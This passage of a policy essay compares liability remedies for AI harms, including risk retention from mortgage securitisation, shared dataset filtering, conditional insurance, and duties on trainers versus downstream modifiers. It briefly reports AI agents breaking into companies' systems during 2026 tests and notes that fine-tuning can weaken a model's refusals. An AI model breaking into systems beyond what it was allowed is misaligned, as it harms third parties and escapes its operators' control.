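The burden can also fall on volunteers. After a serious flaw in the free logging software Log4j became public in December 2021, a large company sent a list of questions about it to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free download tool curl. Curl doesn't use Log4j, and Stenberg had no contract with the company. The Act tries to limit this by exempting people who publish software outside any commercial activity. Foundations that support such software have lighter duties and don't face fines. But customers can still send questionnaires, and a small company that sells a product has to check its parts even if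 nobody there knows how.

### Mortgages and the 620 credit score

Another remedy is to require anyone who passes on a risk to keep part of it. The best evidence comes from American mortgages. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many lenders sold their loans to firms that pooled them and sold investors a claim on the repayments, a practice called *securitisation*. The lender was best placed to check whether a borrower could repay, but the investors lost money if the borrower couldn't.

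In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether this made lenders careless. Credit scores estimate how likely someone is to miss payments, and investors' rule of thumb was to prefer loans to people who scored at least 620. Somebody with 621 is hardly a safer borrower than somebody with 619, but the lender could sell the first person's loan more easily. If lenders put less effort into checking loans they expected to sell, the loans just above 620 should turn out worse.

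Keys and colleagues found this among more than a million loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans whose borrowers had supplied few documents about their income, more than twice as many securitised loans were just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. About 5 percent of these low-documentation loans defaulted within two years, but the default rate was higher just above 620 than just below it, by a tenth to a quarter of that average. For borrowers who had fully documented their income, the corresponding line was 600, and defaults did not differ significantly on either side of it.

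Mortgage investors could see a credit score or a payslip, but not whether the lender had asked a self-employed borrower hard questions. Keys and colleagues argue that lenders cut back on the checks investors couldn't see. Similarly, someone training an AI model can see how large a dataset is, but not how carefully anyone searched it for medical letters.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute this explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, told lenders to examine applicants below 620 more carefully. Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders followed this advice for all their loans, including those they kept. Loans just below 620 would then perform better than loans just above it because lenders had checked them more carefully, whether or not they planned to sell them.

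Keys and colleagues' main data covered only loans lenders had sold, so it couldn't show whether a loan above 620 was more likely to be sold. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders kept, and found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not. Keys and colleagues replied that this data combined two separate markets, one for Fannie and Freddie and one for private buyers. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18 percent of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The jumps also continued in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had closed.

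Bubb and Kaufman seem to be right about the 620 line, because it is hard to attribute a jump in defaults to sales when sales did not jump too. But their objection applies only to that test. Keys, Seru and Vig's *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012) used data that included loans kept by banks and still found that securitisation affected screening of low-documentation loans to risky borrowers.

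If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the 620 line is evidence that a large buyer can make its suppliers screen. Fannie and Freddie enforced their guidelines through software, contracts and checks on lenders. Some buyers also made lenders take back loans that defaulted soon after the sale. A few large trainers could make similar demands of the curators they pay. Except through donations, they have little hold over Common Crawl, which gives its archive away.

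### What keeping 5 percent did

In 2010 the US Congress required firms that securitise loans to keep at least 5 percent of the risk, and the EU introduced a similar rule in 2011. The medical letter example suggests that a 5 percent share should have no effect on screening. A curator that bore 5 percent of the harm would save only 4 from a check that costs 10, even if nobody else checked.

The explanation may be the form the 5 percent takes. A firm that sells a £100 million pool of loans can keep 5 percent of every part of the pool, or it can keep a £5 million share that absorbs the pool's losses before other investors lose anything.

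| What the firm keeps | Its loss if the pool loses £3 million | Its loss if the pool loses £4 million | Cost to it of the extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twentieth of every part | £150,000 | £200,000 | £50,000 |
| The first £5 million of losses | £3 million | £4 million | £1 million |

With the first-loss share, the firm bears the whole cost of its carelessness until the losses reach £5 million. A curator could similarly agree to pay the first £50,000 of privacy claims over its dataset each year. If claims usually came to less than that, the curator would bear the full cost of each extra leak, and its customers' own insurance would still cover them against a disaster.

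*Risk retention in the European securitization market*, by van Breemen, Schwarz and Vink, found that European investors demanded different returns depending on how the seller had kept its share of the risk.

The American rule exempts most home loans, so the evidence comes mainly from loans on offices, shops and other commercial property. *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine 2018) compares loans covered by the rule with exempt ones. Covered loans were about 3.6 percentage points smaller as a share of the property's value, and borrowers needed more income to cover their payments. These loans also ran into trouble less often than similar exempt loans. But their interest rates were about 0.47 percentage points higher, and lenders hurried to securitise loans in the months before the rule began.

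The effect on interest rates is disputed. Sah and Singh (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*, associate the rule with significantly lower rates, though they also find safer loans. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* (2024) reports fewer defaults but slower growth in lending by banks. Together the three studies provide good evidence that the rule made lending safer, and weaker evidence about what it cost borrowers.

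The largest effects come from Europe. *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* (Hibbeln and Osterkamp, 2020) followed 2.4 million home loans and compared deals in which a bank kept a share with deals in which the same bank did not. When banks kept a share, loans were 58 percent less likely to fall seriously behind. Banks were also about three times as likely to update a borrower's credit rating or revalue the property, and they lost about €112 less per loan each year.

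Those results are mostly about care after the sale. Hibbeln and Osterkamp found no sign that banks had put safer loans into the deals with retention, and EU rules already required banks to assess loans they sold as carefully as those they kept. For a curator, the closest equivalent is maintaining a dataset after release, by checking it against new hash lists or removing a record after a complaint. Few curators do this for long, so the European evidence is encouraging.

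A retention rule is harder to apply to a free dataset, because the curator earns no money from it to pay claims. A university group that had to cover even the first £50,000 might stop publishing. Trainers with money would then buy data or collect their own, and smaller ones would have less data to use.

### Paying specialists to filter shared data

American law lets a firm that securitises commercial property loans hand its first-loss share to a specialist investor. The specialist must examine every loan in the pool and keep the share for at least five years, so it is in effect paid to screen the loans and risks its own money if they default.

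Baack's proposal for Common Crawl also relies on specialists, though without the financial stake. These organisations would keep adjusting their filters as critics found faults and words changed meaning. He also wants trainers to have a wider choice of filtered versions, so that one group's idea of acceptable text doesn't shape every model.

The economic case for sharing the work is strong. If 20 trainers each spend 10 checking the same files in the same way, they spend 200 in total and learn no more than one of them would alone. A specialist could check the files once for 0.5 per trainer. In the medical letter example, a published record of the check would also save the trainer and the deployer from guessing whether anyone had screened.

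Somebody has to pay, though, and each trainer would rather use the result for free. The Internet Watch Foundation has partly solved this problem for known abuse images by charging technology companies for membership. Its list is easier to fund than a general filter because almost everyone agrees on what belongs in it and companies risk criminal liability if they ignore the problem. For ordinary text, Hugging Face comes closest to Baack's idea with FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl that it has updated with newer crawls since 2024. But Hugging Face filters FineWeb mainly to get text that trains better models, and it trains models itself.

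Specialists paid by the firms they check have a reason to be lenient. Before the financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could shop around for a favourable rating. A trainer that only wanted a certificate could shop around for a lenient filter in the same way. A levy on large trainers, with a public body choosing the specialists, would reduce that risk but give the body influence over which text models learn from. The body would also have to require more than one method, because a single filter's mistakes would spread to every model, as the C4 word list's mistakes did.

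### Insurance with conditions

Insurance can give a party a reason to screen even if it is too poor to fear a lawsuit. Suppose the law makes the curator liable for the whole harm and requires it to insure. If nobody checks, the letter certainly leaks, and the insurer has to charge 100, leaving out its expenses and profit. On the same basis, it can charge 20 with one check and 4 with two independent checks.

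| Checks | Cost of checking | Premium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 24 |

Even a curator with almost no assets would now choose two checks, because it pays for the risk in advance through its premium. This works only if the insurer can see whether the checks took place. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and the curator saves money by skipping the checks. A curator that earns less than 24 from the dataset would have to close.

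Trout points to nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and share their recommendations with operators. American operators also formed their own inspection body. When one company ignored its warnings, the body took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. He expects insurers of catastrophic AI risk to act similarly. They would have few past claims on which to base a price, so they would have to study the models themselves. They would also have to pool their money, so they would not need to worry about a rival copying their safety research.

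The comparison may be too hopeful, because nuclear engineers could agree on what makes a valve safe more easily than anyone can agree on what makes an answer to a medical question safe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and customers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind needs. It concludes from nuclear accidents that only governments can guarantee full compensation once claims exceed what private insurers can pay.

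In late 2025 the American insurers WR Berkley, Great American and AIG asked regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims linked to AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general business liability cover. A company whose policy has such an exclusion would have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself.

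Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling chatbot cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in San Francisco, comes closest to making screening a condition of insurance. Customers have to pass an audit against the company's own standard, which includes tests for leaked data and harmful answers.

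Exclusions give a deployer more reason to screen because it bears the loss, but they make the injured person less likely to be paid if the deployer is small. Compulsory insurance would fix that only if insurers sold cover that small firms could afford. Otherwise the requirement would in effect ban small deployers, or push them towards a few large suppliers that could insure on their behalf.

### Trainers, downstream developers or both

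All these remedies require deciding which party should carry the duty. The practical case for choosing trainers is that few companies train the most powerful models, and those companies have the money and staff to test them. Trout adds that as AI systems act more independently, their users can do less to prevent harm, so the developer becomes the cheapest cost avoider.

Williams and colleagues accept that rules should start with trainers but argue that downstream developers can undo what those rules achieve. They define downstream developers as anyone who modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. A modification can weaken a model's refusals or make it more capable. The trainer can't foresee every change, and a modifier may not know enough about the original model to test its own work properly.

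They compare three approaches for the EU and the UK:

- *Regulate downstream developers directly.* They could have to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But there are many of them, spread around the world, and the cost falls hardest on small ones.
- *Make trainers limit the risks of modification.* This involves few companies, but some would probably restrict what customers can change more than safety requires. If their safeguards failed, the regulator might have no power over the modifier.
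- *Add no new rules.* Governments could publish guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies. That is cheap but may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and duties on model trainers that extend to the risks of modification. They also say governments should be ready to regulate downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Such regulation would select modifiers by the danger they can create, which is harder to measure than the computing power they used but more relevant. Aviation rules already treat modifications this way, requiring anyone who makes a major change to an approved aircraft to get the change approved.

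In comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that regulators should focus on the organisations that deploy algorithms, because their decisions matter most to society. NTIA concluded in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers and deployers should both be accountable. It also wanted developers to explain intended uses to deployers, and deployers to report back on what happened in practice.

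*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes keeping the business that uses the AI as the main responsible party while also regulating its suppliers according to their contribution to the risk. The paper comes from a university project that Microsoft funds, though its conclusions would place more obligations on suppliers like Microsoft.

Sharing responsibility by contribution sounds fairest, but if that means dividing the compensation, firms will free-ride, as they did with the medical letter. Firms have a reason to do their part if each is given a specific task and must pay for the whole loss if it skips that task. A regulator can also match the tasks to what each party can do. For instance, a trainer could filter dangerous biology out of the data, and a hospital's supplier could test the finished tool on the hospital's own cases.

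The dispute is sharpest over models with public weights. If trainers carry most of the duty, publishing a model becomes riskier than renting one out, even though filtering before training can make some releases safer. If the people who modify models carry most of it, many of them will be individuals whom no authority can find. Any rule strong enough to prevent the worst modifications will probably also keep some open models from being released.

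### Proposals in the US Congress

The main American proposals of late 2026 focus on the developers of the most advanced models. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, describes three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress had passed none of them by 4 December.

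Only the SAFE AI Act would change who pays, by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That could give a claim to companies like those whose systems AI agents broke into during tests in 2026. The EU's product liability directive doesn't cover such companies. The Act's final wording would determine whether a chatbot that repeats a medical letter has taken an action against the patient.

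If it did cover the letter, the developer would be in the same position as the trainer under channelling, with a reason to check the data and to pay a curator for a second check. A curator that gives its data away would still owe nothing. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
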